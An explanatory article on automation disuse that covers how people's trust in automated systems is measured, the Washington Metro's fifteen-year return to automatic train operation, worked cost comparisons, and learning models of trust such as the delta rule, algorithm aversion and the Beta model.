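# Automation disuse: how distrust of automated systems builds up, persists and fades

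## What automation disuse is and how trust in machines is measured

Automation disuse means leaving an available automated system switched off or ignoring its output. It is a topic in human factors, the field of psychology and engineering concerned with how people work with machines. Disuse often begins after a system makes an error and can last long afterward. It can be sensible when the system performs worse than the person, but people also give up systems that would have served them better than working alone.

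The Washington Metro went through a long period of automation disuse. Its automatic train operation system uses equipment on the tracks to control acceleration, braking and speed, while a human operator handles the doors and watches the line. In June 2009, a Red Line train hit a stopped train, killing nine people and injuring 80, and Metro switched to manual driving. According to WTOP's local news report *Metro expanding full train automation to all lines*, the whole network returned to automatic driving only in 2025.

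In 2010 the National Transportation Safety Board found a faulty track circuit, according to WTOP's *Metro’s early tests of automated trains are positive* (2025). Track circuits are part of the equipment that detects where trains are. Progressive Railroading's *WMATA returns use of ATC on all Metrorail lines* (2025) adds that automatic operation was not the cause. So Metro switched off the part that drove the trains after a failure in the part that detected them. This was not clearly a mistake, because automatic driving depends on the same detection equipment, and a person at the controls can also look out of the window.

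### Use, misuse, disuse and trust

Most of the vocabulary dates from 1997, when Parasuraman and Riley defined four terms. Use is voluntarily switching automation on or off. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring a system or make bad decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation. They say it is commonly caused by false alarms, which often occur because designers ignore how rare the hazard is. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the people who have to do it, and it can lead to both misuse and disuse.

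Calling disuse "neglect" already implies criticism. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), go further and describe disuse as the failures that occur when people reject what automation can do, which makes disuse a mistake by definition. It is clearer to use "disuse" only for the behaviour and to judge separately whether it was a mistake. Disuse also varies in degree. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, describe a continuum from using a system too little to abandoning it for manual control.

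Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour of using the system or acting on its output. They link the two through a chain of steps taken from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein: beliefs about a system shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust therefore, in Lee and See's words, "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". Suppose a plant operator has watched a controller hold a temperature steady all week. She believes it is competent, trusts it and means to use it, but she may still not use it because she is too rushed to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

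They also distinguish several ways in which trust can fail to match a machine. Poor calibration means that trust is higher or lower than the system's capability warrants. Poor resolution means that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Low functional specificity means that a person trusts or distrusts the whole system instead of its separate parts. The Washington case may be an example of low functional specificity, though not a pure one, because one part depends on another.

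### Ratings, switches and agreement

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, sort the existing methods into self-report, behavioural and physiological measures. For self-report, participants usually rate how much they trust the system, either once at the end or after each trial. Ratings after each trial let the experimenter track changes in trust. Physiological measures include heart rate, skin conductance and eye movements.

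Behavioural measures depend on the task. If a machine can run a process by itself, experimenters record how often people switch to manual control. For an aid, which gives advice or warnings while a person decides, they record whether people take the advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of AI advice and describes two common measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions in which the person agrees with the advice. The switch fraction is the share in which the person changes an initial answer after seeing the advice. Measuring switches requires collecting an answer before showing the advice, which 20 of the 22 studies did.

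Agreement alone is a poor measure of an operator's trust in an aid. If each question has two possible answers and their errors are independent, an aid that is right in 85% of cases and an operator who is right in 75% will agree 67.5% of the time, even if the operator never looks at the aid. They will both be right in 63.75% of cases and both wrong in 3.75%. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) avoids this problem by counting switches only where the person's first answer and the AI's prediction differ.

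A false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong, and a miss is a failure to warn when something is. Compliance means responding when the alarm sounds, while reliance means getting on with other work when it is silent. Drnec and colleagues report that frequent false alarms reduce compliance, because people spend time verifying each warning before they act. Frequent misses make people monitor the system more closely. An operator may therefore ignore an alarm's warnings but still rely on its silence, a difference that a single measure of "use" would not show.

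### Why the measures diverge

People's ratings of their trust in a system are only weakly related to their behaviour. In a doctoral dissertation, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, Patton (2023) collected published correlations between people's trust ratings and their use of a system or agreement with it. The weighted average was 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, so trust would account for about 2% of the variation in use. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and the highest came from a study with six participants.

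These studies compared people with one another and found that those who trust a system more do not reliably use it more. This doesn't mean that someone whose trust collapses will keep using the system as before. Experiments that change the system's reliability provide more direct evidence on that question, and in them trust and use do move together, but at different rates. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a review of such experiments, found that higher reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised use.

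Some studies find a stronger link. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between questionnaire scores and following an AI's advice, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed it. The link may be stronger partly because the questionnaire covered people's intentions as well as their beliefs, and intentions are closer to behaviour. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* criticises many self-report scales for mixing beliefs and intentions.

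Much of the remaining gap probably comes from other factors in the decision. Drnec and colleagues point to experiments in which operators reported high trust in an automatic controller and then chose manual control. Self-confidence, the operator's expectation of how well they would do the task without the system, may help explain this choice, because a person can trust a machine but trust themselves more.

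People can also rely heavily on systems they distrust, as students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) did with AI. One student called the AI "terrible at math" but used it anyway because there was nobody else to ask at two in the morning.

Following advice may also have little to do with trust in its source. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with a chatbot and counted how often it persuaded them. When participants never learned the correct answers, a consistently unhelpful assistant still persuaded them 48% of the time. This measure doesn't separate trust in the assistant from the strength of each argument.

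People who distrust a system may check its output rather than simply use or ignore it, though checking takes time. A participant in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* said, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Patton's figures on eye movements fit this. People who trusted a system more looked at it less, with an average correlation of −0.31 after she excluded a study that measured monitoring differently.

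*Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* mentions in passing that behaviour may offer nothing to observe if there is no interaction. This is the most awkward limit for the study of disuse. Once someone has stopped using a system, their recorded behaviour is the same refusal each time, and changes in their trust will show up only in ratings, if anybody still collects them.

### When disuse is a mistake

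Disuse is a mistake when the operator could expect better results with the system than without it. This comparison has to include the harm errors cause and the time and effort spent on checking.

In the earlier example, the aid is right in 85% of cases and the operator in 75%. Over 100 cases, an operator working alone makes 25 errors, while one who always follows the aid makes 15. If each error costs $100, ignoring the aid leads to ten more errors and costs an extra $1,000, so disuse is a mistake.

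Now suppose the operator has to check each recommendation before acting on it, perhaps because the employer requires it, and that checking takes more effort than deciding alone. Assume for now that checking leaves accuracy at 85%. The aid prevents an average of one error in every ten cases, which saves $10 per case, so it is worth using only if each check costs less than $10.

| Way of working, over 100 cases | Errors | Cost of errors | Cost of checking | Total |
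|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 25 | $2,500 | $0 | $2,500 |
| Aid, followed without checking | 15 | $1,500 | $0 | $1,500 |
| Aid, each check costing $4 | 15 | $1,500 | $400 | $1,900 |
| Aid, each check costing $12 | 15 | $1,500 | $1,200 | $2,700 |

If each check costs $12, the operator is now right not to use the aid, even though it is as accurate as before. This holds only if the checks are compulsory. If the operator may follow the aid without checking it, doing so is still the best choice.

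Checking normally changes accuracy as well. Write *q* for the share of cases the operator gets right with the aid and the checks, *h* for the share the operator gets right alone, *L* for the cost of an error and *c* for the cost of a check. Using the aid with checks beats working alone when

$$(q - h) \times L > c.$$

If the checks catch ten of the aid's 15 errors and overturn none of its correct answers, *q* is 95% and a check is worth up to $20. But people also overrule good advice, and Patton notes that human operators often make the pair less accurate than the machine alone. If *q* falls to 80%, a check is worth at most $5.

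Errors rarely all cost the same. If the aid's 15 errors are all misses at $300 each and the operator's 25 errors are all false alarms at $50 each, the aid's errors cost $4,500 and the operator's cost $1,250. The operator is then the better choice, despite being less accurate.

All of this judges a way of working by the results the operator could expect beforehand, whereas experiments more often score single decisions afterwards. Under what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, anyone who receives correct advice and ends with a wrong answer has under-relied, and anyone who rejects wrong advice and answers correctly has relied appropriately. If errors are independent and there are two possible answers, the operator and the aid from the example disagree in about 32 cases out of 100, with the aid right in about 21 of them and the operator in about 11. An operator who always rejects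 the aid's advice in these cases would therefore be scored as relying appropriately in about a third of them, despite getting about ten fewer answers right per 100 cases than by always following the aid. Likewise, a single rejection of correct advice is weak evidence that the decision to reject it was a mistake.

The Washington case shows how hard this calculation is in practice. The Washington Times (2025) reports Metro's figure that an end-to-end trip on the Red Line became eight minutes shorter after automatic driving returned. But WMSC's *ATO Training Inspection* (2025), from the rail system's safety regulator, counts 133 station overruns on the Red Line between the restart in December 2024 and late January, 119 of them in automatic mode. The error rates of the two modes can't be compared without the number of stops in each. Metro also identified two buttons that override automatic stopping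 as a possible cause of the overruns, so people and the machine may share responsibility for some of them. On the Green and Yellow lines, which restarted later, WTOP reports 25 overruns in the first ten days, compared with 40 in the Red Line's first ten.

On these terms, suspending automatic operation while Metro inspected its track circuits is easy to defend, since a second undetected train could have killed more people. A fifteen-year suspension is harder to defend, but distrust may not explain all of it. Mass Transit's *WMATA begins automatic train operation on entire rail system* (2025) mentions training, testing and the safety commission's agreement as steps taken before automatic operation fully returned.

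The benchmark shows whether disuse is a mistake, but not how it begins or why it persists. Researchers have four explanations, which partly overlap. The first is that distrust is a learned estimate, which people revise up or down as they watch a system succeed and fail. The second is that errors weigh more than successes, so a system can lose more trust through one failure than it regains through one correct result. The third is that people choose between relying on the machine and relying on themselves, and tend to stay with whichever they chose last. The fourth is that disuse prevents its own correction, because people who have stopped using a system no longer see the cases in which it would have been right.

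## The view that distrust is an estimate learned from outcomes

The most charitable explanation of distrust is that operators keep track of how often a machine works and trust it accordingly. On this view, losing some trust after an error is sensible, because the error is evidence that the machine is less reliable than they thought. It is harder to say how much one error should count against a long run of successes, and whether people give it roughly that weight.

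### The pasteurization plant

Many models of trust build on an experiment that Lee and Moray published in 1992. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurization plant and could set each of its two pumps and its heater to automatic or manual control. According to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), participants completed ten training trials and 50 experimental trials over three days, and a pump failed to respond accurately on trials 26 and 40. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every trial.

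Trust fell when a fault occurred and then recovered, though not all at once. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, his doctoral thesis on the same kind of plant, reports that the effects of faults spread over several trials. An equation that uses only the current trial can't reproduce this. Lee and Moray therefore fitted a time-series equation that also includes the trial before. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2∗R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the coefficients. With a term for random variation added, the equation is

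$$T_t = 0.57\,T_{t-1} + 0.062\,P_t - 0.013\,P_{t-1} - 0.74\,F_t + 0.296\,F_{t-1} + a_t$$

- $T_t$ is the trust rating after trial $t$. The term $0.57\,T_{t-1}$ carries 57% of the previous rating forward, so trust has some inertia.
- $P_t$ is the plant's performance as a percentage of the best possible. Ten extra points of performance raise trust by 0.62 at once, and the small negative term for the previous trial takes back about a fifth of that on the next trial.
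- $F_t$ is the size of the fault. It is zero when nothing is wrong, and runs from 1, for a pump that is off by 15%, to 4, for one that is off by 35%. A current fault lowers trust, while the positive term for the previous trial's fault speeds up the recovery.
- $a_t$ is random variation that the other terms don't explain.

If performance holds steady at 80 and there are no faults, trust settles at 9.1. A 30% fault that lasts for one trial ($F = 3$) cuts trust to 6.9, but it recovers to 8.7 on the next trial and reaches 9.0 two trials later. If the fault continues, trust sinks to about 6.0 and stays there. A real fault would also reduce performance, so trust would fall further in both cases. Operators who behaved like this would lose trust quickly, but a single fault would not deter them for long.

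The equation includes only one past trial. Moray told Raeth and Reising that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Older faults still have a small effect because the equation includes the previous rating, which depends partly on the rating before it.

The equation describes these ratings well enough, but it is a weak basis for a general theory. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, object that it doesn't explain why trust should be a sum of these terms, and that it requires measures of performance and faults that other settings may not have. Another problem is that Raeth and Reising define $P$ as the joint performance of the operator and the automation. If an operator rescues a bad batch by hand, $P$ rises, and the equation predicts that she will trust the system more because of work she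 did herself.

### The delta rule

A trust rating of 7 is neither correct nor incorrect. An estimate of reliability, the share of cases in which a machine is right, can be compared with the truth. The simplest model of how people might learn it is the delta rule, which psychologists use for many kinds of learning:

$$\text{new estimate} = \text{old estimate} + \alpha \times (\text{outcome} - \text{old estimate})$$

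The outcome is 1 if the machine was right and 0 if it was wrong. The learning rate $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how far the estimate moves towards the latest outcome.

Suppose an operator's estimate is 0.90 and her learning rate is 0.1. One error lowers the estimate by 0.1 × 0.90, to 0.81. A success then raises it by only 0.1 × 0.19, to 0.829. After six successes the estimate is 0.899, and a seventh brings it back above 0.90.

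This operator loses trust much faster than she regains it, but she isn't biased against the machine, because she uses the same learning rate for errors and successes. An error changes her estimate more because it is further from what she expected. When her estimate is 0.90, an error lowers it by 0.09 and a success raises it by 0.01. If the machine is right nine times in ten, the gains and losses cancel out on average.

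*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* reports that earlier research found failures affect trust much more strongly than successes do. An unbiased learner using a fairly reliable machine would show the same pattern. To show that people weigh errors more heavily, an experimenter therefore has to find a higher learning rate after errors than after successes, not just a bigger drop in trust. A machine that people expect to fail would make a useful test, because at an estimate of 0.30 the delta rule predicts that a success will move trust more than twice as far as an error.

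The delta rule also gives old outcomes less weight than recent ones. At a rate of 0.1, an outcome loses half its influence after about seven further cases. This is useful if the machine's reliability changes. Suppose a controller has worked in 90 of its first 100 cases and then fails once. An operator who counts every case equally puts its reliability at 0.89, while one who was at 0.90 and follows the delta rule drops to 0.81. If the controller has not changed, equal counting is the better method. But if it has broken and now works only half the time, equal counting will still give an estimate of 0.78 after 40 more cases, while the delta rule's estimate will be close to 0.50.

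How much trust a machine's record supports depends on whether the machine has changed. A long record of success is good evidence about an unchanged machine, but it may be nearly worthless after a software update or damage to a sensor. An operator who sees one unexpected error often can't tell whether such a change has happened.

Raeth and Reising built a similar trade-off into a simulation for the US Air Force. They replaced the single past trial in Lee and Moray's equation with an average over a longer period, in which the weight of past events declined gradually for experienced pilots and steeply for inexperienced ones. In a simulated three-hour mission with seven failures, predicted trust fell as low as 19% of its maximum for the experienced pilots and 14% for the inexperienced ones, but the inexperienced pilots got back to 90% about 17 minutes sooner. A longer memory made the fall shallower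 but kept the failures in the average for longer. No pilots took part, so these figures only illustrate the effects of the assumed weights.

### Which learning rule fits people

In 2024 Strickland and colleagues compared the delta rule with seven other models, using data from three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues. In these experiments, undergraduates at the University of Western Australia sorted vessels on a map into six types. For each vessel, the students gave an answer, rated their confidence in it, and then accepted or rejected an automated aid's recommendation. The screen then showed the correct answer alongside their decision and the aid's advice, and they used a slider to judge how likely the aid was to be right about the next vessel.

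Strickland and colleagues left out 20 of the 260 students, who had apparently not engaged with the slider. The other 240 were spread over eight conditions:

| Experiment | Vessels | Reliability of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 90% or 60% for the first 40 vessels, then 75% in both conditions |
| 2 | 160 | 75% throughout, or alternating between 95% and 55% every 40 vessels, with one condition starting high and another starting low |
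| 3 | 160 | 90% for 40 vessels, then 30%, 50% or 70% for the next 40, then 90% again |

Nobody warned the students when the aid's reliability changed. On average, their judgements of it moved towards the true level, but lagged behind and never fully caught up. The most recent outcome had a large effect on these judgements.

The rival models differ in what people do with the outcomes they have seen:

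- In a Bayesian model, people assume that the aid has one fixed reliability and count every outcome equally.
- In the "if it ain't broke" model, people keep their estimate until the evidence against it becomes strong, and then jump to a new one.
- In three memory models, people judge the aid by recalling particular past cases.
- In a baseline model, they don't learn at all.

The remaining two are the ordinary delta rule and the two-kernel delta rule, which has two learning rates. In the two-kernel version, a person keeps a slow estimate and a fast one. She normally answers with the slow estimate, but uses the fast one when the two differ by more than some threshold, because a gap that large suggests that the aid has changed.

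Strickland and colleagues scored the models on how closely they fitted each student's judgements, with a penalty for extra parameters. The two-kernel rule came first in seven of the eight conditions and second in the other, where one student's unusual answers had tipped the result towards a memory model. The ordinary delta rule also fitted fairly well, but a single learning rate couldn't match both the strong reaction to the latest outcome and the slow underlying drift.

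The averages from the condition that began at 95% reliability show how the winning rule works. The slow rate was 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 0.30. Suppose both of a student's estimates stand at 0.90 when the aid makes two errors in a row and then gets one right:

| Latest outcome | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Her answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
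| Error | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| Success | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.85 |

Her confidence collapses after the second error, and one success restores nearly all of it. People's actual answers vary a good deal around these values. Still, if most people learned this way and went on seeing outcomes, distrust after a couple of errors would be sharp but very brief, and it would not keep anyone away from a useful machine for months.

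In the condition where the aid stayed at 75% reliability throughout, the Bayesian model fitted the students' judgements worse than the baseline that assumes no learning. The model's assumption of fixed reliability was true in this condition, so counting every outcome equally was the best way to learn. The students instead reacted strongly to the latest outcome. This was understandable, because they couldn't know that the aid was stable, but it made their estimates less accurate than the record allowed.

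The study's design gives another reason to doubt that people's estimates simply reflect the record of outcomes. Each block of eight or ten vessels contained a fixed number of errors, so an error made the next recommendation slightly more likely to be right. The students nevertheless lowered their estimates after errors. In one of the memory models, people recall what followed similar sequences, which would have led them to expect a success, and this model had the worst score in all eight conditions.

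The winning model also doesn't describe everyone. For 83% of the students, one of the models clearly fit better than the rest. Among these students, one of the two delta rules fit best for 26% to 61%, depending on the condition, and the "if it ain't broke" model fit best for as many as 37%. A supervisor watching people of this second kind would see no reaction to several errors and then a sudden loss of trust, and might wrongly attribute the whole loss to the last error. The no-learning baseline fit best for 4% of students when the aid's reliability dropped to 30%, and for 47% when it dropped only to 70%. Some of the students who showed no learning may not have been trying, but a small, temporary drop is also easy to miss.

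These students saw at most 160 recommendations each and had no other task. Strickland and colleagues suspect that expert operators who have seen thousands of cases revise their estimates only when something notable happens, as the "if it ain't broke" model describes. Busy operators may stop tracking reliability for a while and rely on their earlier judgement.

### Failures that fade from memory

Under the delta rule, a person keeps one running estimate that summarises everything she has seen. In instance-based models, she stores separate experiences and recalls some of them when she makes a judgement. In one version that Strickland and colleagues tested, she recalls a single past case, more often a recent one than an old one. She distrusts the machine if she recalls a failure, but a minute later she may recall a success and trust it. Her estimates, averaged over many recollections, would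 match those of the delta rule.

The two kinds of model differ in how they treat periods without new outcomes. Under the delta rule, an estimate changes only when a new outcome occurs. In many instance-based models, memories also weaken with age. A common assumption is that a memory's strength is proportional to $t^{-0.5}$, where $t$ is its age, so it fades quickly at first and slowly later.

Suppose an operator uses a controller once a day, and it works for nine days and fails on the tenth. The next day, she estimates its reliability by averaging her ten memories, weighted by their strength. The failure is the most recent memory and therefore the strongest, so her estimate is 0.80. She then doesn't use the controller for 30 days. The failure is now 31 days old and the successes are between 32 and 40 days old, so all ten memories are about equally strong. Her estimate has risen to 0.89, close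 to the unweighted average of 0.90, although she has seen nothing new.

If every memory lost the same percentage of its strength each day, the memories' relative strengths would never change, and neither would an operator's estimate. An operator whose controller failed on the first day she used it has no successes to remember, so time can't restore her trust unless she still has some earlier expectation to fall back on. Instance-based models therefore predict that a break will help most when a machine has failed after a period of working well.

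Strickland and colleagues' results don't test this prediction, because their memory models are based on the number of cases, not days, and the students judged one vessel after another. Only experiments that include a period without contact with the system can show whether trust recovers during it.

### What an estimate leaves out

Learning from outcomes explains why trust roughly follows reliability and why it usually recovers after a fault. It explains disuse less well, because the decision to use a machine also depends on how well the operator would do alone, and the delta rule estimates only the machine's reliability. In Lee's second experiment, the model had to include people's self-confidence and individual biases, as well as their trust, to predict their use of the automatic controllers. Strickland and colleagues modelled the students' judgements of the aid but not their decisions to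 accept or reject its advice.

The models also treat all errors alike. This did no harm in the vessel task, because the aid's errors were unrelated to the vessel's features. But real machines often fail under conditions that people can recognise. A doctor who knows that an algorithm does badly with patients who have certain symptoms can ignore it for them and follow it for everyone else. A single estimate of reliability would be too high for the first group and too low for the second. If her overall record seems to show distrust, she may just have a good knowledge of where the algorithm fails.

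People also learn from what others tell them. Lee and See describe research in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. In Hutchinson and colleagues' third experiment, the students heard beforehand that the aid had been right 90% of the time, and their fitted starting estimates averaged between 0.77 and 0.84. In the other two experiments, where students heard nothing beforehand, the averages ranged from 0.58 to 0.78. A delta rule can include such information in its starting estimate, but it has no term for a rumour or an accident report that arrives partway through.

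The most serious gap concerns outcomes that people never see. Many people who stop using a system get no feedback on whether it would have been right. In his fourth experiment, however, Lee found that operators of the pasteurization plant monitored automation more often when they distrusted it, and the students in the vessel task learned whether the aid had been right even when they had rejected its advice.

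If the student whose estimate fell to 0.38 after the aid's two errors would be right 75% of the time on her own, her estimate implies that she should now ignore the aid. If she still sees whether its recommendations are correct, one correct recommendation raises her estimate back to 0.85, and she has reason to use the aid again. If she doesn't, the delta rule leaves her estimate at 0.38 however good the aid is, because the rule changes an estimate only when she sees an outcome.

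## The view that errors count for more than successes

An operator who sees every outcome could still come to distrust a reliable machine if each failure reduces her trust more than each success raises it. More feedback would not correct her distrust, because she would keep overweighting new errors.

Several experiments seem to show that people give errors more weight than successes. For example, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had people supervise a process with an aid that identified faults, and found that the aid's failures affected trust more strongly than its correct recommendations did. But an unbiased learner's trust in a fairly reliable machine would also change more after a failure than after a success. Trust that ends up lower than the machine's record supports would be better evidence of bias.

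### Algorithm aversion

The best-known evidence comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015). The title is their term for people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm, and their five studies tested whether seeing an algorithm err makes people do this.

In the first study, 361 people acted as a business school's admissions officer. They predicted how well real past students had done, as a percentile of their class, from details such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made predictions from the same details. Three groups began with 15 practice cases and learned the true result after each one. One group saw only the model's predictions, another made only their own, and the third did both. A control group skipped the practice.

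Everyone then had to choose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their pay for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. Collins, in *An example data analysis*, went back to the original data and counted the choices:

| Forecasts seen in practice | Chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59 of 91 | 65% |
| Their own | 57 of 90 | 63% |
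| The model's | 23 of 90 | 26% |
| Both | 21 of 90 | 23% |

Seeing the model make forecasts made participants less than half as likely to choose it, while seeing their own errors hardly affected their choice. Yet the model's forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own.

The model's advantage was hard to spot in this task. Those earnings imply that over 15 practice cases, the model would come within five percentiles of the correct answer about 2.7 times and a participant about 2.1 times. The model's average error was 23 percentiles and the participants' was 27, but only 61 of the 90 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model make the smaller average error.

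That excuse doesn't apply to two later studies, in which people ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model was off by about four places on average and the participants by about eight. People who had seen the model's forecasts were still less likely to bet on it than people who had not. In the larger study, with 1,036 participants, this was true even of those who had seen the model outperform them.

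In another study, people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. As before, those who had seen the model err chose it less often, so pride in one's own forecasts isn't the whole explanation either.

Participants made all of these choices right after the practice cases and could not revise them. The studies therefore show that errors make people less willing to use an algorithm, but not how long this aversion lasts.

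### How far people's opinion of the model fell

People may abandon a model after seeing it err because they expected far too much of it. In the larger airline study, Dietvorst and colleagues asked people how many of the 50 states the model would rank exactly right. The true figure was 6.0. People who had seen no forecasts guessed 30.4 on average, while those who had watched the model guessed 15.2, which was half as many but still much too high.

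The admissions study shows the same pattern. The control group estimated that the model would come within five percentiles 47% of the time, while people who had watched only the model estimated 28%. The model's earnings imply a true rate of about 18%. On both questions, seeing errors made people's beliefs more accurate.

Opinions of the human forecasters fell just as steeply on the question about exact ranks. People with no practice expected to get 16.7 states exactly right, and those who had practised on their own expected 8.4, but the true figure was 2.2. This counts against the claim that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans. Dietvorst and colleagues' ratings of confidence on a five-point scale support the claim better. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human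 in only one.

People did judge the model more harshly than its record deserved on one question. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants in the larger airline study how many places the model's forecasts were off by on average. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own said 6.5, although the model's average error in practice had been 4.4. They correctly put their own average error at 8.3, so they knew the model was better than they were but underestimated its lead by more than half. People who had seen neither set of forecasts guessed 5.1 for the model, which was closer to its actual error.

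This result meets the test for bias, but it is fairly weak evidence. Individual guesses varied widely, so a few very high ones may have raised the average. In the smaller airline study, people who had seen the model gave lower estimates of its error than the control group, though the difference could be due to chance.

Some participants in the larger study didn't bet on the model even though they expected it to get more states exactly right than they would. Among participants with that expectation, 63% of those who hadn't seen the model's forecasts bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had. Their estimates of its accuracy therefore don't fully explain why they rejected it.

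### Why a machine's error might weigh more

High expectations of machines, a common explanation, don't explain why anyone's estimate of a machine would end up below its actual record. The control group's guess of 30 exact ranks out of 50 suggests that people do expect too much, but a person can start with high expectations and still learn without bias. Under the delta rule, such expectations make the estimate fall more steeply at first, and further experience then brings it into line with the record.

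People may instead be looking for exceptional accuracy. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes later research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti, who suggest that people are not averse to algorithms as such but will take risks for a chance of an outstanding forecast. Such people might prefer a forecaster who is sometimes exactly right but often far off to one who is always fairly close. The 2015 results fit this explanation poorly, because every group in the larger airline study thought the model was more likely than the human to get a state exactly right.

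Beliefs about learning may also matter. Participants told Dietvorst and colleagues that humans were better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. Anyone who believes this has a reason to discount a human's past errors, since the human may not repeat them. A model that never changes will keep the same error rate, but that is no reason to reject it if the rate is already lower than the human's is likely to become.

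Errors on easy cases seem to damage trust particularly badly. In a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues, cited by Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues, people looked for targets with the help of an automated aid. People whose aid failed on easy targets also distrusted it on difficult ones, where they disagreed with it more often than people whose aid had failed only on difficult targets. They also performed worse overall. It made little difference whether the aid's errors were misses or false alarms.

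The inference behind this is reasonable when applied to people. A student who can't add will probably not manage calculus. But different tasks may be hard for a machine. Suppose half of an operator's cases are easy for her and half are hard. She is right in 98% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, while the aid is right in 80% of each.

| Way of working | Easy cases right | Hard cases right | All cases right |
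|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 98% | 60% | 79% |
| Aid always followed | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Aid followed only on hard cases | 98% | 80% | 89% |

The aid will make mistakes on easy cases that look absurd to her. If she stops using it altogether because of them, she gets ten fewer answers right in every 100 than if she followed it only on hard cases. She would be right to ignore it on the easy cases, but not to extend that distrust to cases where it does better than she does. If nobody tells her the correct answers, the easy errors may also be the only ones she notices.

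### A model with unequal weights

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, built a model of trust that allows failures to count for more than successes. It keeps two running totals, $a$ for successes and $b$ for failures, with starting values that reflect a person's initial attitude. Each success adds $w_s$ to $a$, and each failure adds $w_f$ to $b$. Predicted trust is the first total's share of the two:

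$$\text{trust} = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

This is the average of a Beta distribution, a probability distribution over values between 0 and 1, so the model is usually called the Beta model.

Suppose an operator's trust is $a/(a+b)$, where each success adds 1 to $a$ and each failure adds 3 to $b$. If she starts with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, her trust is 0.75. An immediate failure raises $b$ to 4 and lowers her trust to 3/7, or 0.43. If she instead sees 90 successes and 10 failures first, $a$ is 93 and $b$ is 31, so her trust is again 0.75, but another failure lowers it only to 0.73. In both cases she then needs nine successes to get back to 0.75.

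Trust therefore becomes steadier with experience, whereas under the delta rule the latest outcome always has the same influence. Guo and Yang found that most of their participants' trust varied at first and then stabilised. Because the model never discounts old outcomes, it responds slowly when a machine improves or breaks. Guo and Yang assume that the machine's ability stays constant.

The level at which trust settles depends on the two weights. If the machine's reliability is $r$, then after $n$ cases it will have had about $rn$ successes and $(1-r)n$ failures. With starting totals $a_0$ and $b_0$, trust is about

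$$\frac{a_0 + w_s r n}{a_0 + b_0 + w_s r n + w_f (1-r) n}$$

As $n$ grows, the starting totals matter less and less. Leaving them out and dividing top and bottom by $n$ gives the long-run value:

$$\frac{w_s r}{w_s r + w_f (1-r)}$$

If successes and failures have equal weight, trust settles at the machine's reliability, $r$. If failures weigh three times as much as successes and the machine is right 90% of the time, trust settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), which is 0.75.

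| Reliability of the machine | Trust with equal weights | Failures weigh twice as much | Failures weigh three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Extra weight on failures lowers trust only slightly in a nearly perfect machine but a great deal in a moderately good one. It can also lead to permanent disuse. Suppose an operator would be right 80% of the time on her own, and she treats her trust as an estimate of how often the machine is right. If she counts each failure three times, she would reject a machine that is right 90% of the time and make ten more errors per 100 cases than if she had used it. She would accept the machine only if it were right more than 92% of the time.

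This prediction doesn't depend on the details of the Beta model. A delta rule whose learning rate is three times as high after errors as after successes would fluctuate around the same long-run values. In both models, the operator never comes to trust the machine as much as she should, even though she sees every outcome.

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance task. The participants steered four drones while looking for threats in the drones' images, with the help of automatic alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each trial. When Guo and Yang fitted the model to these ratings, the weight for failures was generally higher than the weight for successes. They also tested the model's predictions by leaving out one person at a time and predicting that person's trust from the other participants'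 data and a few of the person's own ratings. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for an adapted version of Lee and Moray's equation.

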